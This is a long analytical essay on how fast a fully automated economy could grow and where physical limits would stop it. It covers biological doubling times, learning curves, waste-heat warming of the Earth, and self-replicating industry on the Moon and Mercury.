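Some living things already reproduce faster than Binder's solar farms would. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that live on sunlight) double every couple of hours in good conditions. Duckweed, a small floating plant, takes a couple of days. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar looked at animals with brains, because machines that rebuilt an economy would have to respond to instructions and switch from copying themselves to making other things. Fruit flies mature in seven days and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days, or nearly one doubling a day. Rats take about six weeks to double.

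These examples show that physics allows objects with bodies, senses and simple nervous systems to double in days. Flies do so, which means that machinery doesn't have to take years to copy itself just because it is complicated.

The doubling times of algae, flies and rats are weaker evidence about how fast an industrial economy could double. Algae cannot generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy across a continent. Flies and rats eat food that plants have already made, so their doubling times leave out the energy supply, which Binder's calculation is meant to measure. They also cannot make steel or computer chips, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that flies may be too limited to rebuild the physical economy.

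Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Human populations grow by perhaps 4% a year at most, and an economy is more complicated than a person. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to the difficulty of finding food. Well-fed farm chickens grow far larger in six weeks than a wild chick could. He added that each human must spend years learning, whereas a computer can copy a trained AI in full.

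The reply about learning is convincing. The chicken example is less so, because growing one bird quickly is not the same as reproducing the species, and neither answer accounts for the number of different materials and parts an economy needs. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could double, but biology establishes neither a maximum speed for robots nor a speed they are sure to reach. Organisms did not evolve to maximise growth in a factory, so engineers might beat biology, or they might find that metal and silicon cannot match it.

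Nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that could build almost any structure, might combine the speed of microbes with the abilities of factories. Small machines can work faster because they have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material more quickly. This is speculation, since no such general-purpose machines exist. Even if they did, Binder argues, batteries and power lines would take about as much energy to make as before, and a nanotechnological economy that relied on them would still take weeks to double. If it did all its work where the sunlight fell, he could not rule out a doubling time of several days.

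### Extrapolating from learning curves

Davidson and Hadshar also tried to predict the fastest doubling time from past falls in cost. Many products become cheaper at a fairly regular rate as firms make more of them, a pattern known as a learning curve. Each time the cost of robots halved, their number would grow twice as fast.

Their calculation starts with about 100,000 humanoid robots, whose number doubles in a year. They assume that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power robots that use 100 watts each, as a human body does. That is enough for 100 trillion robots, a billion times the starting number. If costs halve every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, a billionfold increase would make robots a thousand times cheaper and cut the doubling time from a year to about nine hours.

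The doubling time is extremely sensitive to how quickly costs fall as production grows. It drops below a day only if costs halve at least once every 3.5 doublings of cumulative production, and Davidson and Hadshar's own data for energy and chemicals include rates as slow as one halving every ten. Solar panels are a useful check because their price record is long. Fraunhofer ISE reports that module prices fall by 26.7% each time cumulative production doubles, so they halve every 2.2 doublings.

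The size of the starting stock matters just as much. Humanoid robots can multiply a billionfold because hardly any exist, but there are already many steelworks, mines and power stations, so they have less room to multiply. Using 5% of the sunlight would increase the world's energy supply only about 500-fold. The last column below applies the same method to industry as a whole.

| Doublings of production that halve the cost | Example | Final doubling time if production grows a billionfold | If production grows 500-fold |
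|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots, by one investment firm's estimate | 0.03 seconds | 18 hours |
| 2.2 | Solar modules | 49 minutes | 22 days |
| 3 | Whole economy | 9 hours | 46 days |
| 5 | Slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range | 6 days | 3.5 months |
| 10 | Slowest energy and chemical industries | 46 days | 6.5 months |

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation leaves out other equipment, and that any kind with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest. This is a serious flaw, because robots cannot double in nine hours if the steelworks that supply them take six weeks to double. The last column is a better guide, though still a rough one. It suggests that learning could cut the doubling time to weeks or months before industry reached that share of the sunlight, and that a doubling time of less than a day is unlikely.

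Learning curves also have no lower limit, so they don't account for the minimum energy that production requires. If the solar curve continued for a billionfold increase, panels would double in under an hour. Binder's lightest design takes about seven hours, even though it leaves out batteries, a power line and factories and assumes that every material is made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy. Past prices may also be a poor guide to speed because solar manufacturers had years to learn from each doubling, and no one knows whether engineers could learn as much from one that lasted a few days.

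### Machine tools and chips

A power supply that can double in two weeks is not enough to make the whole economy double that fast. With present methods, Binder's automated economy takes one to two years to double. In Part 4, he tested the effect of free energy on his leaner version of American industry. The shortest doubling time fell only from 7.2 months to 5.5, because steel, machine tools and other equipment then limited growth. For the whole economy to double in weeks, all of these would need improvements as large as the one he proposes for solar power.

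He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but the long supply chains behind vehicles, robots and chips are much harder to analyse from first principles than a sheet of plastic film. For chips, Shulman cites the largest manufacturer, TSMC, which had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. Even if TSMC could have spent all that revenue on new plants, its capacity would have taken about a year to double. He argues, plausibly, that AI chips would be valuable enough to justify much higher prices, but higher prices alone would not make a chip plant quicker to build.

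A Samsung engineer is far more pessimistic about the next few years. In *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the engineer estimates that even if capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, chip output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year instead of 7%, a rate that would double output in eight or nine years. But the estimate covers only the next two or three years, barely long enough to build and equip a new chip plant.

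## When steady growth would meet the limits of heat and sunlight

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can shed only by radiating infrared light to space. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet with a new source of heat warms until it radiates as much as it receives. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that human energy use, if it kept growing at the rate of the time, would in less than two hundred years produce heat comparable to what the Earth receives from the Sun.

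Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance for an average square metre of the Earth as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts on each square metre that faces the Sun. A is the albedo, the share of light that the planet reflects, which is about 0.3. Dividing by four spreads the light over the whole globe, night side included, and leaves 238 watts. Q is waste heat, T is the surface temperature in kelvins (K), σ is a physical constant and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. From a starting temperature T₀ of 288 K, or 15°C, the warming is

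ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

World energy use of 20 terawatts, spread over Earth's 510 million square kilometres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much, so waste heat hardly affects the global climate today. The table applies the formula to larger amounts of heat from fusion or fission. The effects in the last column come from studies that Balbi and Lingam cite.

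| Heat released, compared with present energy use | Watts per square metre | Warming | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.04 | 0.01 K | None |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 1.2 K | Comparable to climate change so far |
| 520 times | 20 | 6 K | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide |
| 1,080 times | 42 | 12 K | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 4,300 times | 170 | 42 K | The planet starts to lose its water to space |
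| 11,000 times | 432 | 85 K | Water boils at the surface |

In the fifth row, a case MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, fusion produces half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the Earth. They correctly expect warming of "tens of degrees". The formula gives 42 K if they mean sunlight above the atmosphere and 25 K if they mean sunlight at the surface.

All these figures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out changes to the atmosphere and the ground. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, the same as the waste heat in the hundredfold case, and climate scientists' central estimate of the eventual warming is about 3 K, compared with 1.2 K from the formula. If people accepted 2 K of extra warming, fusion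 and fission on Earth could supply between 65 and 170 times present energy use. That is six or seven doublings, although the oceans contain enough deuterium for dozens.

### Why solar power heats the planet less

A solar panel turns some of the light that hits it into heat on the spot, and the electricity it makes becomes heat wherever someone uses it. But most of that light would have warmed the ground anyway. The darker panel adds heat to the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

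Balbi and Lingam express this as

Q = P(A − Aₚ)/(1 − Aₚ)

where Aₚ is the panel's albedo and P is the power it captures. For a panel that reflects nothing, the extra heat is 0.3P. On this reckoning, solar power heats the Earth less than a third as much as fusion that supplies the same power.

That is the best possible case, as they acknowledge, because P includes all the light the panel absorbs, and a real panel turns only part of it into electricity. If the panel converts a share η of the incoming light, each watt of electricity adds (A − Aₚ)/η watts of heat. A panel that reflects 5% of the light and converts 20% adds 1.25 watts, over four times the idealised figure. At 25% efficiency it adds one watt. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the absolute limit for any solar device at about 70%, and at that efficiency the panel would still add 0.36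 watts.

Fusion and fission add more heat than solar panels for the same amount of electricity, because power stations that boil water release most of their heat without converting it to electricity. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, note that a typical coal plant releases two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, and that nuclear plants do no better. The electricity also ends up as heat, so each watt delivered adds three watts of heat in total. Ordinary solar panels add less than half as much.

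The panels' location matters more than their efficiency. An albedo of 0.3 is the average for the whole planet, including clouds, but panels cover a particular surface. Bright desert sand reflects about 35% of sunlight, while open ocean reflects only about 6%.

| Source of one watt of electricity | Extra heat, in watts |
|---|---|
| Coal, fission or fusion with steam turbines | 3 |
| Panels of 20% efficiency on bright desert | 1.5 |
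| Panels of 20% efficiency, at the planet's average albedo | 1.25 |
| Panels of 40% efficiency on bright desert | 0.75 |
| Perfect panels, at the planet's average albedo | 0.3 |
| Panels of 20% efficiency on open ocean | 0.05 |

The desert figures are slightly too high, since clouds and air would have absorbed some of the light that the sand reflected. This error is far too small to change the contrast with the ocean. Floating panels would supply a hundred times present energy use while warming the planet by less than 0.1 K, whereas generating the same electricity from fission would warm it by 3.5 K even without feedbacks.

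Floating panels would still move heat from the sea to wherever people used the electricity. If people used all 2,000 terawatts on land, they would release an average of about 13 watts of heat per square metre of land. Balbi and Lingam warn that large solar farms already warm some regions and cool others, so nobody can confidently predict the effects of a much larger build-out.

Another advantage of collecting solar power on Earth is that it cannot heat the planet to boiling. Even if perfectly black panels covered the entire surface, the only additional heat would come from the 30% of sunlight that Earth now reflects. The planet would warm by at most about 27 K, which would still be catastrophic.

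### Murphy's case against endless growth

The best-known version of the heat argument comes from the physicist Tom Murphy. In *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), on his blog Do the Math, he noted that American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650, and that the same growth would bring a "thermal reckoning" within a few hundred years. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022) uses 2.3% for the world, a convenient rate because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. Starting from 18 terawatts, the world would use about 100 terawatts in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. After just over 400 years, energy use would exceed the total sunlight reaching the Earth, and the surface would reach boiling point at about the same time. After 1,300 years, energy use would exceed the Sun's entire output.

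Murphy offers this to show that growth at the historical rate has to stop, not as a forecast. He expects that growth to stop much sooner, because it was made possible by a growing population and a one-time supply of fossil fuel, and neither will continue for centuries. Growth in energy use has already slowed over the past 50 years. The economist Noah Smith, replying in Noahpinion, accepted the argument about heat.

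Murphy's second conclusion, that GDP must stop growing soon after physical output does, is more open to dispute. Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when their output stops growing, and GDP still grows tenfold every century. Physical goods would then make up 5% of GDP after one century and 0.5% after two. Murphy finds this absurd, since one rich person could then buy the world's food supply and raise the price. But farming has already become a tiny part of American GDP, and nobody has cornered the country's food market, because farmers could grow more if prices rose. Murphy's argument is stronger for a resource whose supply is fixed, where it matches the growth models in which an essential input takes an increasing share of income.

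### Nachtrieb and Smith's five limits

In April 2026 Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith applied the same kind of calculation to AI in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They consider five limits. The first is using up all the fuel on Earth, which is nearly all deuterium. The next three are boiling the planet, using all the sunlight that reaches it, and using the Sun's whole output. The last is the speed of light, which restricts how fast people could reach new stars.

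Their rule for dating each limit is the formula ln(H)/g in different letters:

t = k/r

Here r is the growth rate of energy demand and k is roughly the logarithm of the headroom. The value of k is 9.1 for sunlight on Earth, 10.0 for the boiling limit and 30.6 for the Sun's output.

If energy demand grew 3% a year, it would match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 300 years, and the heat from using that energy would boil the planet in 333. Deuterium would run out after 680 years. Demand would reach the Sun's output after 1,020 years and the speed-of-light limit after about 1,340. At 15% growth, the planet would boil in 67 years, within a human lifetime, and deuterium would run out after 147. Demand would reach the Sun's output after 204 years and the speed-of-light limit after 237.

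Nachtrieb and Smith make one small error in their arithmetic. They start from a planet at 255 K, the temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of 288 K roughly halves the heat needed and shortens the time to boiling from 67 years to 62.

A more basic problem with the deuterium dates is that a fusion economy on Earth would reach the heat limit long before it ran out of fuel. By the time industry burned the last of the deuterium at 15% growth, it would be using energy nearly four billion times as fast as people do now. Each square metre of the Earth's surface would then have to give off more than twice as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's. Their computer simulation leaves out the climate, so supply keeps up with demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, more than a century after the date their own formula gives for the oceans boiling.

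### Where the 15% comes from

The growth rate is the weakest part of the paper. Nachtrieb and Smith take it from data centres, whose electricity use has grown by about 15% a year over the last five years. They attribute all of it to AI, although data centres also store files, stream video and run company software. They then apply the 15% rate to the world's energy use, but data centres accounted for 1.5% of electricity in 2024, or about 0.3% of all energy. If data centres alone grew by 15% a year and everything else grew at its usual pace, boiling would come in about 106 years instead of 67.

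Sustained 15% growth would also be a large break with the past. *Kardashev's Conundrum* finds that the energy record divides into distinct eras and that no single exponential describes it. It also cites ten scenarios that other researchers developed for the next thousand years, and energy use is still growing at the end of only four. These scenarios can't establish how likely continued growth is, but they do show that a constant growth rate is a strong assumption.

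Binder's calculations from industrial accounts provide a better argument for rapid growth in energy use than the one Nachtrieb and Smith give. They suggest that fully automated industry could double every year or two, which is several times as fast as growth of 15% a year. Today's data centres offer little evidence about how fast such an industry could grow, because people still build them and staff the factories that make their equipment.

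The paper's model takes demand growth as given, so demand keeps rising whatever happens to prices or temperatures. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it, including expensive electricity, more efficient chips and a shortage of text to train on, but they don't include any of these when calculating the dates.

Boiling is also a poor threshold. David Rosenthal points out in *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) that 67 years is an upper bound, since people could not survive anywhere near 100°C. At 15% growth, the heat-balance formula gives 6 K of warming after 42 years and 12 K after 47. The calculation starts from the energy use of the whole world, including construction, so Rosenthal is mistaken in his other objection, that it omits the energy needed to build the data centres.

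Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper mentions the company's rockets as part of how to get past these limits. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is relevant when judging the paper's description of solar collection in space as "the obvious next step".

### Thirty years from superintelligence to boiling

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé 2026), a discussion paper from the labour research network IZA@LISER, gives an even earlier date. Naudé assumes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, raises GDP growth to 35% a year. If energy use grows 0.9% for every 1% of GDP growth, it would grow by 31.5% a year and take 30 years to rise from 18 terawatts to the 220,000 needed to boil the oceans. Naudé also gives 26 years, but only because he enters 0.35 × 0.9 as 0.35.

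The factor of 0.9 is also doubtful because it is a correlation, which measures how closely GDP and energy use move together, not how much energy use grows when GDP grows. In an industrial explosion, energy use might well grow faster than GDP, since robots and smelters need more energy per dollar of output than offices do.

Naudé recognises that people would die long before the oceans boiled. A healthy person cannot survive more than about six hours at a wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) of 35°C, because sweating no longer cools the body. By the heat-balance formula, the planet would warm by 6 K in about 20 years if energy use grew by 31.5% a year. Naudé presents these claims as part of a much more speculative argument that the Industrial Revolution was a trap of the kind that destroys civilisations. The heat calculation does not depend on that argument, only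 on the assumption that this growth begins at once and continues on Earth for three decades.

### Dates at different rates of growth

The table compares slow and fast growth. The last three rows count time from when automated industry begins to grow at the stated rate, not from today. The second column of dates assumes that all the energy comes from fusion or fission and uses the formula without feedbacks.

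| Growth in energy use | A hundredfold rise (6.6 doublings) | 6 K of warming (9.0 doublings) | All sunlight on Earth (13.1 doublings) | The Sun's whole output (44.1 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 154 years | 209 years | 302 years | 1,019 years |
| 15% a year | 31 years | 42 years | 60 years | 204 years |
| Doubling every two years | 13 years | 18 years | 26 years | 88 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 years | 9 years | 13 years | 44 years |
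| Doubling every month | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months | 3.7 years |

With climate feedbacks, warming would reach 6 K one or two doublings sooner. None of the rows is a prediction, and monthly doublings are close to the fastest that Binder thinks physics would allow. The last column also assumes that industry has moved into space. The table shows that an economy doubling every year would take less than a decade to grow from today's level to one at which heat becomes dangerous.

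The formula gives the planet's eventual temperature, but the oceans delay the warming. Waste heat of 20 watts per square metre would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by roughly 2 K in the first year. If energy use grew by 3% a year, temperatures would roughly keep pace with the heat. If it doubled every month, industry could pass the level that would eventually cause 6 K of warming within nine months, while thermometers still showed almost no change. Stopping growth then would not prevent most of the warming unless industry also cut its energy use. Murphy observes that any system whose warning signs arrive late tends to overshoot its limits. The physics here is simple enough for people to calculate the warming in advance, so the delay would be dangerous mainly if nobody acted on the calculation.

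### When heat slows growth

Extra heat would damage harvests, machines and workers' health well before the planet was hot enough to boil water, so growth might slow gradually rather than stop abruptly. Curtis and Lugauer add this damage to a growth model, using the estimates that economists use for climate change. In the model, productivity rises by 1.9% a year, while the heat released per unit of output falls by 0.4%. The damage lowers output per person by 19% by 2200 and 67% by 2300, and the economy settles with the planet hot but not boiling.

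The mechanism in Curtis and Lugauer's model is sensible, but the dates are more than two centuries too early. The model shows 1 to 2 K of warming from waste heat by 2100. Yet energy use growing by 1.5% a year, the model's starting rate, would only triple by then, and the heat-balance formula gives about 0.04 K of warming for that increase. The model's more durable result is that long-run growth falls to the rate at which people learn to produce more with the same heat. If that rate exceeds productivity growth, waste heat does no damage.

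Abbot and Malani (2025) calculate in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that past improvements in productivity could support economic and population growth totalling 1.2% a year. Similarly, according to Murphy, the world has reduced its energy use per dollar of GDP by 1.1% a year. Such improvements have limits. Electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and LED lamps could become only about three times as efficient as they are now, though computing has much more room to improve. But gains of 1% a year would make no noticeable difference to an economy that was doubling its energy use every year.

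### Ways round the heat limit

One way to offset waste heat is to block some sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, sunshades in space and, as a more remote possibility, moving the Earth to a wider orbit. If energy use grew a hundredfold using fusion or fission, offsetting the added heat would mean blocking about 1.6% of sunlight. A sunshade at L1, the point between the Earth and the Sun where a spacecraft can orbit in step with the Earth, would need an area of about 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly larger than Algeria. An industry a hundred times larger than today's might be able to build one.

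Shading the Earth, however, would allow only three and a half more doublings of energy use beyond the level that causes 6 K of warming without a shade. Blocking all sunlight would let the Earth shed 121,000 terawatts of waste heat at today's temperature, about 6,000 times present energy use, but it would leave the Earth dark, with no solar power and no plants. Removing the greenhouse gases as well would let the ground radiate more freely, but it would allow less than one further doubling, because a surface at 15°C cannot radiate more than 390 watts per square metre.

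A surface at 900 K radiates about 95 times as much heat per square metre as one at 288 K, and an essay in The Space Review imagines fountains of molten salt that radiate heat into the sky. Furnaces already give off heat at such temperatures, but most machines do not. Raising a watt of heat from room temperature to 900 K takes at least two watts of work, which must also be radiated. The method would therefore need several times as much energy as the machines' useful work.

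The other remedy is to move industry off the planet, where it could radiate heat from a much larger area. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests radiators in space. These would suit factories and computers in orbit, since there is no easy way to carry heat up from the ground.

Collecting solar power in space would get past the heat limit only if the smelters and data centres moved there too. If the collectors sent their energy down to Earth, every watt that people used would add a full watt of heat, twenty times as much as a watt from panels on the ocean. In an economy that doubled every year, smelters and data centres would have to start moving to space in large numbers within six to nine years.

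### Damage to land and living things

Other kinds of damage would arrive before waste heat became serious, and carbon dioxide would cause the first of it if industry grew on the fuels it uses now. Naudé cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, raise atmospheric carbon dioxide from about 425 parts per million to 2,000, and warm the planet by 4 to 10 K. If industry doubled every year and kept today's mix of fuels, it would release that much carbon in a little over eight years. The heat from burning the fuel would be trivial compared with the warming from the carbon dioxide.

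Clean energy would eliminate carbon emissions, but the economy would still need mined materials. Naudé also cites a study that puts the world's use of materials at over 90 billion tonnes a year and the sustainable level at 50 billion. If material use grew a hundredfold along with energy, it would reach 9 trillion tonnes a year, equivalent to removing a layer 2.4 centimetres thick from all the land on Earth. Recycling and replacing mined fuel with sunlight would reduce this, but even a tenth of those 9 trillion tonnes would be ten times what people extract now. Murphy thinks the damage accumulating at today's scale shows that the economy is already too large. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who are much more optimistic about growth, also warn that an industrial explosion could bring "environmental destruction, and hard-to-reverse disruption to nonhuman life".

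Solar panels would compete with living things for light. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* argues that taking energy from the Earth's surface on a large scale would make other species much less likely to survive. The effect depends on how much surface the panels cover. The panels for a hundredfold increase would cover about 15% of the ocean. If plankton grew evenly across the ocean, those panels would block about 18 terawatts of the light that plankton now absorb, nearly as much as all human-managed plants use. Fish, seabirds and whales depend on plankton for food.

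Builders could avoid the richest waters, since much of the open ocean supports little life. They could also use deserts, where solar power disturbs the fewest plants and animals on land. But a hundredfold supply would cover most of the world's desert, and deserts are among the places where solar power warms the planet most. Panels there would add thirty times as much heat per watt as panels at sea.

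## Whether industry could expand into the solar system

Industry in space would still have to get rid of its waste heat, but it could radiate that heat from a far larger surface than the Earth's. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an old civilisation that had taken apart a planet the size of Jupiter and spread the pieces in a shell around its star. Around the Sun, at twice the Earth's distance, such a shell would be 2 to 3 metres thick and have two billion times the Earth's surface area. It could use all the Sun's light and still stay at about 4°C.

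Dyson calculated that growth of 1% a year would multiply industry a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, and that taking Jupiter apart would use the Sun's entire output for 800 years. He was telling astronomers what to look for around other stars, and did not claim that people would do this in our solar system. According to the *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, science fiction writers turned his shell into a solid sphere. Most engineering proposals now involve a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its light.

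The surfaces of nearby worlds would not add much room for growth. Mercury is small but close to the Sun, so it intercepts almost exactly as much sunlight as the Earth. The Moon intercepts a thirteenth as much. An economy already using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could double its energy supply about once more by covering both with solar panels. The thirty doublings after that would need free-flying collectors in space.

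### A lunar factory that copies itself

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a self-replicating lunar factory designed in a NASA summer study. The factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed", about the mass that four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would melt lunar soil into a basalt floor, dig up more soil around the edge and separate it chemically. Other machines would cast and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components every year, enough for one copy of itself.

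Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that the seed would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power, a 25-fold range that shows how rough the design was. They also calculated that in 18 years it could grow into an industry making 4 billion tonnes a year, compared with only 13 million if it doubled every year. The larger figure assumes that all the factories work together on each new one, so that it starts helping sooner. This raises the continuous growth rate from 69% to 100% a year, but only if any number of factories can share a job without slowing each other down.

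The hardest problem was closure, a factory's ability to make all its own parts, including the tools that make them. Adding a machine to make one missing part can leave others missing, because the new machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average m new kinds. The factory must then make 1,000/(1 − m) kinds in total, which is 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is one or more, the total grows without limit.

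Freitas and Zachary noted that the world economy makes all its own machines, so a self-sufficient set of machines must be possible at that scale. They did not know how small such a set could be, and the NASA design does not establish the minimum size.

They did calculate whether lunar soil contains enough of each element. The soil needed per kilogram of factory is

R = O/(E × I)

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that processing recovers, which they set at 0.93. The element with the highest R determines how much soil the factory must process.

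| What the factory contains | Elements | Soil per kilogram of factory |
|---|---|---|
| Materials chosen for the lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| The mix that Americans consumed in 1968, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The mix that American industry used in 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply over 90% of the factory's mass, and nearly all the remaining digging would be for a few scarce elements. Freitas and Zachary therefore suggested importing the last 5 to 10% from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. This would work for a factory of fixed size. But an industry making 4 billion tonnes a year would have to import 200 to 400 million tonnes a year, so a rapidly growing industry would soon have to make nearly everything it needs itself.

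### Starting with twelve tonnes

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan that doesn't need a seed that can copy itself. The first shipment would weigh only 7.7 tonnes and contain excavators, two small chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth would control the robots at first. The shipped machines would build a cruder generation from poor alloys, and these new machines would be 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Each later generation would be more capable. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machines of the 1700s and advancing to modern ones within a few decades, with the inventions already known.

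In their model, the lunar industry becomes fully independent after six generations. If the machines make parts at half speed, 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth grows into 156 tonnes with 60 robots. At full speed, 41 tonnes grows into as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. The final industry is about 250 times larger at full speed because the difference in speed compounds over every generation. Sunlight also matters, since having it 40% of the time instead of 70% makes the final industry more than ten times smaller. A site near the poles, where some peaks are almost always lit, would therefore be a great advantage.

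Printing speed matters just as much. The two main cases assume that each printer produces half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial speeds, one generation could take ten years to make the next. A 300-kilogram printer printing 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time needs six months to print its own mass, twice as long as Metzger and colleagues state. They suggest casting most parts in printed moulds, which is faster and probably necessary.

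The model's treatment of chips is its weakest part. In it, lunar industry makes 90% of its electronics in the third generation and 100% in the sixth, but Metzger and colleagues entered those percentages as targets, and the model does not test whether the equipment could meet them. In Fortune's *yes we can build industry in space and we should start now* (2016), Metzger points out that electronics and machinery are among the most automated industries on Earth. This only partly addresses the problem, because an automated chip plant still needs tools and chemicals from many other companies, and a lunar industry would have to make those too.

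Importing electronics, which make up about 5% of the first shipment's mass, would help for a while. If a 40,000-tonne industry doubled every year and kept importing that share, it would need about a million tonnes of electronics in the tenth year. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram on the Moon requires launching about four. Even at the $1,500 a kilogram they hoped for, launching those electronics would cost about $6 trillion that year.

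The design keeps the seed small because launches are expensive and people must run it. A 1982 article in *Space Solar Power Review* objected that no economy had ever grown as fast as earlier plans of this kind assumed. Japan had managed about 10% a year, and the article attributed the usual limit on growth to how much people can produce. Full automation would remove that limit. An Earth economy that had already doubled several times could also afford to send a much larger seed, and starting with 100,000 tonnes instead of 100 would save ten doublings. The industrial explosion on Earth would therefore make expansion into space easier, though it would not by itself solve the problem of making chips on the Moon.

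### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, planned a complete Dyson swarm to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. They considered Mercury, which is about 70% metal, the easiest planet to get material from. Lifting all of it against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10^30 joules, an average of 5.5 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. By Dyson's figures, a kilogram of Jupiter would take about 900 times as much.

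The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Their electricity powers machines that mine the planet, launch the material into space and turn it into mirrors and generators. These send more power back to Mercury to launch more material. All the captured energy goes into construction. The table shows the calculation for each square kilometre of collector, using Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions.

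| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Sunlight at Mercury's distance | 9.0 gigawatts |
| Power delivered to Mercury, at one-third efficiency | 3.0 gigawatts |
| Tenth of that power used for lifting | 0.30 gigawatts |
| Material lifted, at 5.5 MJ per kilogram | 55 kilograms a second |
| Half that is suitable for collectors | 28 kilograms a second |
| New collector area, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre | 7 square metres a second, or 220 square kilometres a year |

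Each collector could therefore launch the material for its own replacement in 1.6 days. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that processing the material and moving it into orbit takes five years, and this delay limits growth. The growth rate g satisfies the same equation as for Binder's solar farms, gTe^(gL) = 1. Here T is 1.6 days and L is five years, which gives a doubling time of 7.8 months.

Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings. If lifting material always took the average energy, the last of Mercury would leave the surface after about 33 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four years. The last collectors would start work five years after the last material left. Only this delay changes in the next table.

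| Time to process and place material | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 months | 5 years |
| 1 year | 2.1 months | 9 years |
| 5 years | 7.8 months | 33 years |
| 10 years | 14 months | 58 years |

The energy assumptions matter less. Using 1% of the power for lifting instead of 10% would extend the project from 33 years to 52, a smaller effect than doubling the delay would have. The assumed processing energy also seems reasonable, at about 100 MJ per kilogram of finished collector, which is somewhat more than manufacturers now use per kilogram of solar panel.

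However, the model counts only the collectors, and assigns no mass or cost to the mines, refineries and launchers that would also have to double every eight months. In Binder's much lighter solar design, including the factories made the doubling time nearly twice as long.

### Why Mercury would overheat

The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, found a more serious problem with waste heat. Any power arriving at Mercury that doesn't become kinetic energy of the launched material turns into heat, and the planet has a small surface from which to radiate it. If Mercury received the Sun's entire output, its surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it all away.

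That figure is too high for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, since most of the collectors have not started working when the last material leaves the planet. In the simplified version above, the working collectors capture only about 0.5% of the Sun's light at that point. But if the nine-tenths of the power that does not lift material became heat on the planet, the surface would still have to reach about 19,000 K. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K, and the most heat-resistant solid known melts at about 4,000 K.

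The temperature the machinery can survive therefore limits how fast anyone could lift the planet. The middle column below assumes one unit of heat for each unit of lifting energy, as thequantummilkman does. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's nine-to-one ratio, which would apply if all the processing happened on the surface.

| Highest surface temperature | Time with one unit of heat per unit of lifting | Time with nine |
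|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 470 years |

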